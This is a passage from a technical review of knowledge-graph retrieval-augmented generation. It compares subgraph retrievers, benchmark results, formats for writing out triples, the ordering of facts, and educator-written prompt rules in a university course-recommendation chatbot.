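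The network might then score the six triples like this (the scores are made up):

| Triple | Hops from Machine Learning to subject and object | Score | Kept at K = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Machine Learning, requires, Statistics I) | 0 and 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| (Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro) | 1 and 2 | 0.85 | Yes |
| (Machine Learning, has teacher, Ana Lind) | 0 and 1 | 0.40 | No |
| (Statistics I, covers, probability) | 1 and 2 | 0.10 | No |
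| (Machine Learning, covers, linear regression) | 0 and 1 | 0.10 | No |
| (linear regression, builds on, probability) | 1 and 2 | 0.05 | No |

Of the two "has teacher" triples, the one about Machine Learning is closer in wording to the question. A network trained on similar questions can learn that in this case the teacher should be two hops away.

On WebQSP, SubgraphRAG's top 100 triples contained 88% of the answers to two-hop questions, compared with 25% for similarity ranking. With GPT-4o as the answering model, SubgraphRAG answered 89.8% of WebQSP questions and 66.7% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly. Its ComplexWebQuestions score is close to ToG's with GPT-4, and it needs only one call to a large model.

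### Choosing one connected piece

SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately, so its selection can fall into disconnected pieces. He and colleagues require a connected subgraph. Their system, G-Retriever, ranks entities and links by similarity to the question and gives the top $k$ of each a prize, from $k$ points down to 1. Everything else gets zero. It then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total prize after subtracting a fixed cost $C_e$ for each link:

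$$S^* = \arg\max_{S}\; \bigl[\, P(S) - C_e \cdot L(S) \,\bigr]$$

Here $S$ can be any connected subgraph, $P(S)$ is the sum of the prizes of its entities and links, and $L(S)$ is its number of links. This is the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. A higher $C_e$ gives a smaller subgraph.

For the college question, let $k$ be 3 and $C_e$ be 2.5. Suppose Machine Learning gets a prize of 3, Statistics I gets 2 and linear regression gets 1. Among the links, Okoro's "has teacher" gets 3, Lind's "has teacher" gets 2 and "requires" gets 1. The best subgraph contains Machine Learning, Statistics I and Ben Okoro. Its prizes add up to 9, and subtracting 2.5 for each of its two links leaves 4. The "requires" link has a prize smaller than the 2.5 subtracted for it, but the algorithm includes it because it connects the parts with larger prizes.

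In the same example, G-Retriever can't use similarity to rank one teacher link above the other, because it compares the question with the text of each link and both links have the text "has teacher". If the two prizes were swapped, the best subgraph would contain Ana Lind and leave out Ben Okoro.

In tests by Li and colleagues, G-Retriever's subgraphs contained 55% of the answers on WebQSP, compared with 94% for SubgraphRAG. SubgraphRAG sent more triples, but on ComplexWebQuestions it still had better recall when Li and colleagues cut its selection to the size of the other systems'. *AGRAG* (2025) gives a medical example of a related problem, in which a plain minimum-cost tree returns only the two facts that had already matched the question. Researchers still use the tree method as a first step. In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026), it produces a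 candidate subgraph, and a trained retriever then selects from it.

### Calls, training and missing links

| Method | Language-model calls per question | Training needed | If a needed link is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal query | One to write the query, usually one to answer | None with a capable model | The query returns nothing |
| ToG | At most 22; averages of 7.6 to 14.3 on nine datasets | None | The search may find another route, or the model may fill the gap from memory |
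| RoG | One to plan, one to answer | Fine-tuning a language model for the graph | The plan matches nothing, though another plan may |
| SubgraphRAG | One | Training a small network | The prompt still gets its full number of triples, without the missing one |
| G-Retriever | One | None to select the subgraph | The tree may connect through other links or leave the answer out |

(He and colleagues do train another part of G-Retriever, a graph network that passes information about the subgraph to the language model.)

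The number of calls to large models doesn't reflect all the time and computation that retrieval takes. Li and colleagues timed retrieval on WebQSP at 6 seconds for SubgraphRAG, 672 seconds for G-Retriever and 948 seconds for RoG, which runs a 7-billion-parameter model to write its plans. These times exclude fetching the neighborhood from the graph.

Many systems also can't search a full graph. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, many retrievers need too much computation on graphs with more than roughly 100,000 links, so researchers usually extract a smaller graph for each question first. For ComplexWebQuestions, many papers use graphs that reach only two hops from the question's entities, although some questions need four. A retriever can't find facts left out of the smaller graph, and papers often don't report how it was built.

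### Tests against known correct subgraphs

If a system answers wrongly, the retriever may have missed a fact or the model may have misread the facts it received. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which triples each question requires. Most have approximated these triples with the shortest paths between the question's entities and the answer.

Shortest paths can be misleading. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct path goes from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild and then to "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path goes directly from him to "saint" and reaches the right answer using his status instead of his grandchild's. For four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belonged to the correct subgraph.

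Cattaneo and colleagues therefore built GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions with known correct subgraphs in Wikidata. After GPT-4.1 had written each question and its query, a program ran the query to check the answer and the supporting triples. About two thirds of the 1,622 test questions need more than one hop, and about 70% name at least two entities. The team gave every system the correct starting entities, so the test leaves out entity linking. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, wrote all the final answers:

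| System | Needed triples retrieved | Retrieved triples that were needed | Average number of triples | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 36.1% | 37.1% | 4 | 41.7% |
| ToG | 32.8% | 7.0% | 8 | 53.0% |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 40.7% | 27.2% | 7 | 56.6% |
| RoG | 54.7% | 24.0% | 72 | 67.5% |
| SubgraphRAG | 79.1% | 1.3% | 200 | 78.2% |

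Plan-on-Graph, which is related to ToG, breaks the question into parts. Graph-Constrained Reasoning, a successor to RoG, restricts the model to paths that exist in the graph. It was at a disadvantage here because it could search only two hops, as longer searches took too long.

SubgraphRAG had by far the lowest precision but the most correct answers. Only two or three of its 200 triples mattered, but GPT-5-mini could usually find them, while the model could not make up for facts that more selective systems had left out. SubgraphRAG's advantage depends on the model that writes the answer. With the older GPT-4o-mini, its lead over RoG shrank from 11 points to 4. The systems also sent very different numbers of triples, so the table compares complete designs and does not show which search method works best with the same number of triples.

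The methods rank differently on GTSQA than on older tests. In published results with GPT-4o-mini, Plan-on-Graph answered 75.0% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly, second to Graph-Constrained Reasoning. With the same model, Plan-on-Graph came last on GTSQA, at 32.9%. The older questions are mostly simpler, and Cattaneo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30 to 60% of the items in such sets are factually correct.

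Individual failures reflect how each method works. For example, one question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country that is home to the Nauru Reed Warbler. The first link is "endemic to", a relation that never appeared in the training questions. RoG retrieved nothing because it planned with familiar relations such as "country of origin", and with "native bird", which doesn't exist in the graph. Plan-on-Graph found the country but stopped too early. SubgraphRAG and ToG both found the three needed triples, which SubgraphRAG ranked 5th, 8th and 9th.

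Questions that combine several entities caused different problems. One such question was which genre an artist shares with a painting that is identified only by its painter and museum. ToG explored only from the artist and ran out of rounds. SubgraphRAG found the painting but missed the triple that gives its genre, perhaps because no training question had required another hop after combining two clues. RoG found all four triples needed.

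Training retrievers on correct subgraphs instead of shortest paths also improves their results. When Cattaneo and colleagues did this, RoG's score rose from 64.2% to 67.5% and SubgraphRAG's from 75.1% to 78.2%. They then tested the GTSQA-trained retrievers on Mintaka, a set of human-written questions. GPT-5-mini already answered 79.1% of these without a graph. SubgraphRAG raised this to 85.8%, while RoG added less than a point. The much larger gains on GTSQA are therefore a poor guide to how much a graph helps when the model can already answer most of the questions without one.

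### When the link is missing

All these methods depend on links already in the graph. ToG can sometimes answer a question despite a missing link. In the Australian example from Sun and colleagues, it finds a triple naming Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplies his party from what it learned in training. The answer is correct, but the graph supports only part of it.

Missing links are especially common in graphs that programs extract from text. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) shows a graph made from an article on butterflies, with separate entities for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". If no link joins them, a search that starts at one can't reach facts stored under another. Merging the four entities permanently would create errors, since only female butterflies lay eggs.

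INSES adds temporary links during the search. In each round, a language model picks useful triples around the current entities and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system also adds entities whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the current ones, even if no link connects them. The model can discard unhelpful additions in the next round. The search runs for at most six rounds by default.

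Gao and Metaxas tested this on three sets of multi-hop questions, with graphs extracted from text and GLM-4 as the language model. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly:

| Question set | Model-led search alone | With similarity links |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32% | 44% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57% | 63% |
| HotpotQA | 53% | 58% |

The similarity links helped on all three sets. The complete system also uses an ordinary text search for questions that look easy, which raised the scores further, most of all on HotpotQA.

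A separate test used three programs to build graphs from the same 100 articles. INSES retrieved enough evidence more often than each program's own retriever, with average improvements of 4.7%, 9.1% and 27.5%. It improved most on the biggest and noisiest graphs and least on the graphs with the fewest links per entity. If bridging gaps were the main benefit, the graphs with the fewest links might be expected to improve most, so much of the improvement may come from the model's filtering or from weak competing retrievers.

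A similarity link is also only a guess. In a college graph with duplicate entries, it could usefully connect "Statistics I" to "Intro Statistics" if both name the same course. But it could just as easily connect "Statistics I" to "Statistics II", and the search would return the wrong teacher unless the model distinguished the two courses.

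## How are the chosen facts written as text?

Writing the same selected triples in a different format can change the prompt's length fivefold. In tests on models from 2024, the format also affected how many answers were correct, though newer models seem to handle most formats that include readable names.

### Three facts in five formats

The simplest format is the plain list of triples used so far:

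```
(Machine Learning, requires, Statistics I)
(Machine Learning, has teacher, Ana Lind)
(Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro)
```

The same facts as sentences take about as much space:

```
Machine Learning requires Statistics I. Ana Lind teaches
Machine Learning. Ben Okoro teaches Statistics I.
```

JSON, a general data format that most programming languages can read, groups the facts by subject:

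```
{
  "Machine Learning": {
    "requires": ["Statistics I"],
    "has teacher": ["Ana Lind"]
  },
  "Statistics I": {
    "has teacher": ["Ben Okoro"]
  }
}
```

The grouping puts everything about one course in one place, at the cost of extra brackets, quotation marks and indentation.

Turtle is a way of writing RDF, the web's standard model for graph data. RDF gives each entity and relation a unique identifier, often a code, and stores its name separately:

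```
ex:R1 rdfs:label "requires" .
ex:R2 rdfs:label "has teacher" .
ex:1 rdfs:label "Machine Learning" ;
     ex:R1 ex:2 ;
     ex:R2 ex:3 .
ex:2 rdfs:label "Statistics I" ;
     ex:R2 ex:4 .
ex:3 rdfs:label "Ana Lind" .
ex:4 rdfs:label "Ben Okoro" .
```

To find out who teaches Statistics I here, you have to look up the code for the course (ex:2), the code for the relation (ex:R2) and then the name behind ex:4. The codes do have a use, since they keep apart two courses with the same name. JSON-LD stores the same RDF data in JSON's syntax, which makes it longer still:

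```
{"@graph": [
  {"@id": "ex:R1", "label": "requires"},
  {"@id": "ex:R2", "label": "has teacher"},
  {"@id": "ex:1", "label": "Machine Learning",
   "ex:R1": {"@id": "ex:2"},
   "ex:R2": {"@id": "ex:3"}},
  {"@id": "ex:2", "label": "Statistics I",
   "ex:R2": {"@id": "ex:4"}},
  {"@id": "ex:3", "label": "Ana Lind"},
  {"@id": "ex:4", "label": "Ben Okoro"}
]}
```

(Complete Turtle and JSON-LD files also need a few opening lines that define prefixes such as "ex".)

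Numbered codes are optional, and the college could have written "ex:requires" instead of "ex:R1". Wikidata does use numbered codes, such as P166 for "award received". *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation* (2023) uses Turtle for its tests because of the format's "strong resemblance to natural language", but numbered codes remove most of that resemblance.

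The standard formats are more useful when the model has to write facts as well as read them, because a program can check what it writes. *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which a model receives a broken Turtle or JSON-LD document with the parser's error message and has up to three rounds to repair it.

### Tokens and scores in KG-LLM-Bench

Many developers have assumed that any reasonable format works equally well. To test this, Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025), in *KG-LLM-Bench*, gave seven models the same facts in five formats. The facts came from a Wikidata-based graph of present and historical countries, and each prompt contained a subgraph of 200 triples. There were five tasks, with 100 questions each:

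- checking whether a given triple is in the subgraph
- finding the shortest path between two entities
- counting an entity's links of one type
- counting an entity's neighbors that have a certain property
- finding the entity with the most links

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The fifth format, YAML, groups facts the same way as JSON but uses indentation and dashes instead of most of the punctuation.

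| Format | Mean tokens per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| List of triples | 2,645 | 0.41 |
| YAML | 2,903 | 0.41 |
| JSON | 4,505 | 0.42 |
| Turtle | 8,171 | 0.35 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 0.34 |

JSON scored highest, about one point above the list, but used 70% more tokens. JSON-LD scored seven points below the list and used five times as many tokens, even though Markowitz and colleagues had shortened some of the identifiers.

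The ranking changed with the task. JSON did better than the list on both counting tasks, probably because it puts the links to be counted next to each other. The list was slightly better for finding the entity with the most links, which is the one named most often in the list. Turtle and JSON-LD were best at finding shortest paths, with 11% correct compared with 5% for the list and JSON, but most of that lead came from one model, Amazon's Nova Pro.

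The best format also differed by model. The table below averages the original questions with a second version in which invented names replaced the real ones. (The invented names made almost no difference, so the models were not simply recalling facts about countries.)

| Model | Best format | Worst format | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Turtle, 51.5% | JSON-LD, 47.1% | 4.4 |
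| Llama 3.3 70B | JSON, 46.8% | JSON-LD, 29.4% | 17.4 |
| Nova Pro | JSON-LD, 46.3% | YAML, 44.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | List, 44.9% | Turtle, 27.8% | 17.1 |
| Nova Lite | JSON, 42.3% | JSON-LD, 32.4% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | List, 38.2% | Turtle, 35.3% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | List, 25.9% | Turtle, 16.3% | 9.6 |

The size of the differences between formats is more informative than which format scored highest. Nova Pro's best format beat the plain list by less than one point, which is too little to base a system's design on. For Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, however, the wrong format lowered scores by about 17 points. Some of Llama's loss may come from the scoring, because the model often wrote out its reasoning and did not follow the required answer format. Under more lenient scoring, it did very well on shortest paths with Turtle and JSON-LD.

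*GTA* (2026) responds to this variation by choosing a format for each question, but its tests use plain graphs, where the links have no names like "has teacher".

Other projects have tried to shorten the text or make it easier to process. *JTON* (2026) is a variant of JSON that writes repeated field names once, at the top of a table. It used 32% fewer tokens than compact JSON, and the average comprehension score across ten models rose by 0.3 points. The test did not involve knowledge graphs, where a table saves less because records often have different fields. *KG2Code* (2026) instead rewrites facts as executable code. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its average input was the longest of the five methods compared.

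### A test with newer models

A more recent study, Canedo's *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), reports different results for Turtle. It tested three models that it calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three smaller ones (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The study includes 16 experiments with a total of 30,841 trials. Some of the experiments vary the grounding instruction or the irrelevant facts instead of the format.

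The 125 questions are about Wikidata entities and come from two existing sets. LC-QuAD 2.0 supplied all 82 questions with one or two hops, and QALD-10 supplied all 43 with three or more. The number of hops here is the number of relations in the question's query, and those relations don't always form a chain. Only 11 of the QALD-10 questions are simple chains like "the teacher of the course required before Machine Learning".

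Canedo used the correct SPARQL query supplied with each question, rather than a retriever, to find the answer path, then filled the subgraph up to 50 triples with real Wikidata facts about nearby entities. This should keep retrieval errors from affecting the comparison, but some subgraphs lacked the answer. The one for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" had facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button, because the linking step had misidentified Alexander Pope.

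Canedo wrote each subgraph in seven formats:

- prose, made by joining the parts of each triple ("Sungkyunkwan University location Suwon.")
- a table with columns for subject, relation and object
- Turtle
- N-Triples, an RDF format that writes every triple out in full
- Cypher
- JSON-LD
- RDF/XML, an older RDF format

The design also includes five orders for the triples: grouped by subject, answer path first, outward from the question's entity, random, and alphabetical. The format comparison always grouped the triples by subject and used a strict grounding instruction. It covered every combination of format, model, and question, for a total of 5,250 trials.

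Each reply received two scores. Answer F1 measured the answer's word overlap with the correct answer. Faithfulness here was the share of triples cited as evidence that were in the subgraph.

### Names or syntax?

Five of the seven formats had almost the same answer F1, between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495. Length does not explain the lower scores. N-Triples was the longest format, at 2,383 tokens for 50 triples compared with 644 for prose, but it scored as well as prose. RDF/XML (1,508 tokens) and JSON-LD (1,642 tokens) were shorter than N-Triples and scored worse.

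Canedo attributes the gap between formats to readable relation names, which only JSON-LD and RDF/XML lacked. A model given "P166" must have learned in training that this means "award received". On one-hop questions, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234, but only 0.021 among the five formats that the study counts as having readable names.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it tested each format only with relation names or only without them. A low score for JSON-LD could therefore come from the missing names, the syntax or both. Separating the two would require testing JSON-LD with names and prose without them. Canedo points this out but did not run that test.

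The study counts Turtle among the formats with readable relation names, but its printed Turtle sample shows relations only as codes such as P17, with the names of the objects added as comments. The RDF/XML sample uses the same kinds of codes and comments. If both samples match what the models received, Turtle got the highest score without readable relation names, and missing names alone cannot explain why RDF/XML scored so badly.

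On three-hop questions, the gap between formats shrank to 0.036. Canedo concludes that format affects how well a model parses single facts but stops mattering once a question requires reasoning. The gap may instead have shrunk because many three-hop prompts lacked the full answer, and a better format can't help a model find an answer that isn't there. All the one-hop subgraphs contained the full answer, but only 11 of 23 three-hop subgraphs did, excluding questions that asked for a count, which would not appear as a fact. The three-hop questions also came from a different question set. This result is too weak a basis for switching to unreadable codes for multi-hop questions.

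Format also affected the evidence that models cited. Turtle had the highest answer F1 but the lowest faithfulness, 0.796, against 0.902 for prose and 0.907 for the table. Cypher initially scored even lower, at 0.686, but Canedo found that the scoring program was rejecting correct citations written in Cypher's own notation. Fixing this raised its score to 0.839. Prose or a table looks like the better choice for a system that shows users its evidence.

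### Why the two studies disagree about Turtle

JSON-LD did poorly in both studies, so the main disagreement is about Turtle, which was close to the bottom in KG-LLM-Bench and at the top in Canedo's test. At least part of the difference comes from how the two studies wrote identifiers, though both used valid Turtle. Markowitz and colleagues used codes for both entities and relations and defined the names elsewhere in the text, as in the college example. Canedo's Turtle put each object's name right beside its code.

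The prompts also differed in length. Canedo's longest format used fewer tokens for 50 triples than Markowitz and colleagues' shortest prompt used for 200. Extra length may do no harm in a 2,000-token prompt but become a problem at 13,000 tokens, especially for weaker models.

The tasks also differ. Most of Canedo's questions ask for particular facts, while *KG-LLM-Bench* includes counting links and comparing entities across the whole subgraph. In those tasks, the layout affects how much the model has to search. Models tested on *KG-LLM-Bench* were better at finding the entity with the most outgoing links than the one with the most incoming. All five formats keep an entity's outgoing links together but scatter its incoming ones.

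The evidence is less consistent when the task is writing database queries. Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting*, gave models parts of two factory ontologies as Turtle or as tables and had them write SPARQL. They measured the share of terms in each query that existed in the ontology and found no consistent pattern. With GPT-3.5 and a simple prompt, for example, Turtle scored 0.93 and the table 0.85 on one ontology, but Turtle scored 0.63 and the table 0.90 on the other.

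Model generation probably matters too. Markowitz and colleagues used models from 2024, some of them small, such as GPT-4o-mini. In Canedo's study, the gap between formats was 0.160 for the smaller models and 0.062 for the frontier ones. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, compared models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters on plain graphs and likewise found that the larger ones were less sensitive to changes of format. Fine-tuning a small model on graph problems sometimes made it more sensitive, apparently because it had adapted to the format in its training data.

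Nobody has run the newer models on KG-LLM-Bench's prompts, or the older ones on Canedo's, so the size of each effect is unknown. For most systems, a plain list or table with readable names is still a reasonable choice, because it is among the shortest options and simple formats of this kind scored at or near the top in both studies.

### Triples or fluent prose?

Models learn mostly from ordinary text, so it seems natural to turn triples into sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) distinguishes several ways to do this: a program can fill in fixed templates, or a model can either rewrite the facts as flowing text or summarize them and leave some out.

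In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) found that raw triples worked better than fluent text. In their first experiment, ChatGPT and two Vicuna models answered questions from three Wikidata-based sets. The same facts appeared as shuffled triples, as triples joined into paths, as sentences made by rules, or as fluent text from a text-generation model. The models generally answered the most questions correctly with shuffled triples and the fewest with fluent text.

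The fluent text might have contained errors, so Dai and colleagues ran a second experiment with documents written by people. Some were Wikipedia articles and others were abstracts of biomedical papers, and human annotators had already extracted the triples from each one. GPT-4 had these scores:

| Questions | With the document | With shuffled triples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one hop | 59.2% | 75.5% |
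| Wikipedia, two hops | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Wikipedia, three hops | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| Biomedical, one hop | 46.7% | 60.9% |
| Biomedical, two hops | 10.5% | 14.7% |
| Biomedical, three hops | 8.1% | 19.7% |

Triples did better than documents in all 30 comparisons, which covered five models and six kinds of question. However, this second experiment favors triples for reasons other than format. Dai and colleagues built the questions from the triples, so the triples contained exactly the facts needed, while the documents also contained other material. The rule-based sentences in the first experiment also did worse than triples, and that comparison is fairer because the sentences use the same facts and no model could have distorted them.

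In Canedo's test, prose and the table scored about the same. Canedo's "prose" is little more than triples with full stops, so this result contradicts Dai and colleagues less than it seems to. It is unclear whether newer models still do worse with fluent text, but there is little reason to rewrite the triples that way.

### When rewriting changes the fact

Fluent rewriting can add details, as in the earlier example about Riemannian geometry, and can also change a fact's meaning. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model changed the meaning in a similar task. To find facts missing from a graph, the paper's system generates candidate triples, many of them false, and a language model judges each one. In one version, the model first turns the triple into a sentence.

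Mistral-7B was given 500 candidate triples with a simple prompt that asked only for a sentence. It changed the meaning of 38 of them (about 8%), typically by turning a false triple into a sentence that seemed true. For example, given (Statistics I, requires, Machine Learning), a model might write that Machine Learning requires Statistics I. When a longer prompt told the model to convert each triple "no matter if it is valid or not" and to avoid negative wording, all 500 sentences kept the meaning of their triples.

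The 8% is for a small model and a set with many false triples, so it isn't a general error rate. A model has less to "correct" when most of the graph's facts are correct. The risk is greatest for facts that are true but surprising, or that changed after the model's training, and these are often the facts the graph was meant to supply. A fixed template avoids the problem because it inserts each fact unchanged, whether or not the result is plausible.

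Writing a triple as a sentence can change the model's judgment even when the sentence keeps the triple's meaning. In another example from Ieng and colleagues, Mistral-7B correctly rejected a triple that placed the pistachio genus in the plant family Theophrastaceae, but accepted the same claim when it was written as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". Neither form was always better for checking facts. When the prompt also included similar triples from the graph, sentences scored higher on a Wikidata-based set (an F1 of 0.91 against 0.84), while triples scored higher on a set drawn from the dictionary database WordNet (0.87 against 0.72).

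### The order of the facts

A list of triples must have an order, although the graph itself has none. The order tests Canedo reports compare two of the five orders, answer path first and random. Across 3,000 trials in two formats, the difference in F1 was 0.006. Prose is the cleaner test, because Turtle and JSON-LD regroup facts by subject anyway, and in prose the difference was 0.003 in the other direction. Another 3,000 trials with 200 triples per prompt also showed no effect. There is no sign that the models overlooked facts scattered through prompts of these lengths.

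Order mattered more for the older models that Dai and colleagues tested, but the effect was inconsistent. They trained a small model to score each triple's relevance to the question, then sorted the triples by that score. On KQA Pro, one of their three question sets, sorting raised Vicuna 13B from 32.8% to 37.6% and lowered ChatGPT from 54.0% to 52.3%. Printing the scores next to the triples helped ChatGPT on another set, LC-QuAD 2.0, but lowered Vicuna 7B's result there by almost seven points.

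Order may still matter for questions about the graph as a whole. Herbst and colleagues explain that with a shuffled list, a model has to go through every link to find one entity's neighbors, and repeat this for each new entity. Looking up one teacher takes a single pass through the list, but tracing a path through a dozen courses takes many. Herbst and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on plain graphs in which random order consistently lowered accuracy.

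## What do experts decide about the prompt?

A program can retrieve triples and write them out by itself, but experts usually make several decisions before and after it runs. They may build the graph and its ontology, choose which relations can enter a prompt, define terms, set rules and design a template for the answer, and judge the results. At the college, for example, somebody has to decide whether "requires" means students must have passed the earlier course or only attended it.

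Papers often cover all of this with the phrase "experts in the loop", which makes it hard to tell what the experts contributed. Two systems from the University of Siegen make a good main case because their descriptions separate most of these decisions. One, by Rasheed and colleagues, writes explanations of recommended courses. The other is a chatbot that answers students' questions about the recommendations, described by Abu-Rasheed, Abdulsalam and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Student Decisions on Learning Recommendations*. (Hasan Abu-Rasheed is the first author of both papers, but one prints the name as Rasheed.)

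### Four kinds of information from the graph

In both systems, a separate algorithm chooses a learning path, which is an ordered list of courses and materials leading to a student's goal. GPT-4 only explains the choice. To help it do so, the explanation system takes four kinds of information from the graph:

- **Curriculum position:** where the item sits among the learning goals, courses, topics and materials that a human curator arranged.
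- **Similar materials:** items that a text-mining program has linked to this one because their content is alike.
- **Communities:** groups of densely linked items, which in this graph tend to match fields of application.
- **Metadata:** the titles and descriptions of the linked items.

Communities help when a course title is ambiguous. Abu-Rasheed and colleagues imagine two courses called "data analysis". One, created by a computer scientist, links to courses on data visualization and database management. The other, created by a health expert, links to courses on patient privacy and digital health records. An explanation that suits the first course could mislead a student about to take the second.

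### Who supplies each line

The prompt has a body and a context. The body restates the student's question as one or more tasks. In the chatbot, the context has four parts: the role the model should play, definitions of terms, rules for the answer, and content from the graph.

To write the definitions and rules, Abu-Rasheed and colleagues surveyed educators and experts in teaching methods. They asked how long an answer should be, what kinds of information it should include or leave out, and exactly what specialist terms mean. They wanted to avoid explanations that a teacher would not accept or use with students. The paper doesn't report how many people they surveyed.

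The prompt below is a reconstruction based on the two papers' descriptions, not a prompt the Siegen group published. It uses the invented college, and the student has asked why Statistics I is on the recommended path.

| Part | Text in the prompt | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Answer as a teacher who advises students on their learning path. | Developers, with advice from educators |
| Definition | "A requires B" means that students must pass B before they start A. | Educators |
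| Rule | Write no more than four sentences. | Educators |
| Rule | Do not predict whether the student will pass. | Educators |
| Recommended path | Statistics I, then Machine Learning. | Recommendation algorithm |
| Graph: curriculum position | Statistics I is a course under the learning goal "Data analyst". | Curator of the learning goal |
| Graph: similar material | Statistics I is similar to Research Methods. | Text-mining program |
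| Graph: community | Statistics I is in a group with Machine Learning and Data Visualization. | Program that analyzes the graph's links |
| Graph: metadata | Machine Learning: "Students fit and test models such as linear regression." | Author of the course description |
| Task | Explain why Statistics I is on the path. | Chatbot program, from the student's question |

The educators' lines contain no facts about Statistics I, so they could stay the same for another course, while the program has to fetch new graph content each time. The lines make every prompt longer, which Abu-Rasheed and colleagues accept in order to reduce irrelevant output, even when it is true. The researchers also adjust the wording of the context to the type of question, but their study did not test how much that wording matters.

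The Siegen group left student profiles out of the prompt to comply with European data protection law, because GPT-4 runs on another company's servers. The model therefore can't take into account whether a student has already passed a similar course, which might be the most relevant fact.

In the explanation system, experts also help design a template, and GPT-4 fills in the gaps. A template for the college might look like this:

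```
In this course you will learn [main topics].
You need it before [next course] because [reason].
It helps you toward [learning goal] because [reason].
```

Experts could fill some of the template's gaps themselves, but Rasheed and colleagues left them all to GPT-4 so that they could compare its text with human writing. A template ensures that each explanation has the parts the educators want, but not that the contents are relevant, since GPT-4 could still fill a "reason" gap with a general remark about the value of statistics.

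### Which questions the chatbot may answer

The chatbot also limits what students can ask. It accepts six kinds of question:

- why the system recommended something
- what the recommendation page shows
- what a student would gain from a material
- how a material relates to others in the graph
- what else there is to know about a material
- how it relates to the student's own situation, such as their daily work

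Everything else counts as "other", even if GPT-4 could answer it. The Siegen group wanted to use the model only for tasks where it was less likely to produce wrong or irrelevant text.

An intent classifier, a program that sorts requests by purpose, assigns each message to one of these seven categories. The chatbot tells the student how it interpreted the question. If the student doesn't confirm that interpretation, the chatbot asks them to rephrase the question. After three failed attempts, it suggests a human mentor. The mentor, the student and the chatbot can then talk in the same chat.

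Abu-Rasheed and colleagues tested the classifier on 182 requests, spread equally over the seven categories, and report an accuracy of 88%. It did worst on questions about why the system had recommended something, as only half of the requests it put in that category belonged there. The group's explanation is that students often ask about benefits or related courses in words that sound like a demand for justification. "Why would I need Statistics I?" could be either kind of question. (The reported figures don't quite fit together. With equal categories, accuracy should equal the average recall, which is 95% in the paper's own table, so the 88% is best taken as approximate.)

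Nine people then tried the chatbot for 60 to 90 minutes each, working through eight scenarios written as short stories. Six were graduate students, two were doctoral candidates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. On average they rated answer quality 4.4 out of 5, speed 4.6, and the design and menus 4.7.

Ratings were lower for the two scenarios in which the chatbot should have declined to answer and redirected the user. The chatbot may have handled these cases badly, or it may have declined correctly and disappointed people who wanted an answer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate scores for whether the chatbot declined when it should have and how satisfied the user was.

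Abu-Rasheed and colleagues meant the study as a proof of concept and do not claim that it shows any effect on learning. They also did not test a version without the educators' rules, so we can't tell how much those rules contributed to the 4.4. One of the researchers played the mentor. The study left out questions about a student's own situation, because everyone received the same recommendation.

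### True answers that a teacher would not give

Some experts whom the Siegen group interviewed about the chatbot's output objected to answers that contained no errors. One said a response was not wrong, but "I wouldn't give this answer to my students", because it did not enable them to reflect. Similarly, four of the five experts who judged the explanation system wanted explanations that help learners see how a course could affect their own lives. Rasheed and colleagues consider this beyond the model and a job for a human mentor. Three of the five also said that both phrasing and word choice affect what an explanation means.

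These objections make irrelevant text harder to count, because someone must first decide what the answer is for. The expert who wanted reflection added that it needs information beyond a plain answer to the question. Suppose an explanation of Statistics I ends by inviting the student to think of a decision at work that better data would have changed. A strict judge would mark that sentence as irrelevant, since the student only asked why the course was on the path, but a teacher might consider it the most useful sentence in the reply.

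Medical researchers have made the judging more formal. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, which finds paths in a medical graph to help a model suggest diagnoses from hospital notes. Two medical professionals rated the output for 92 notes, after two senior physicians had trained them until their ratings reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

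The rating form had separate questions about misread notes, faulty reasoning and omitted diagnoses, but a single question covered both invented facts and irrelevant ones. Readers can't tell from a poor score on that question which fault the raters found.

### Deciding what can enter a medical prompt

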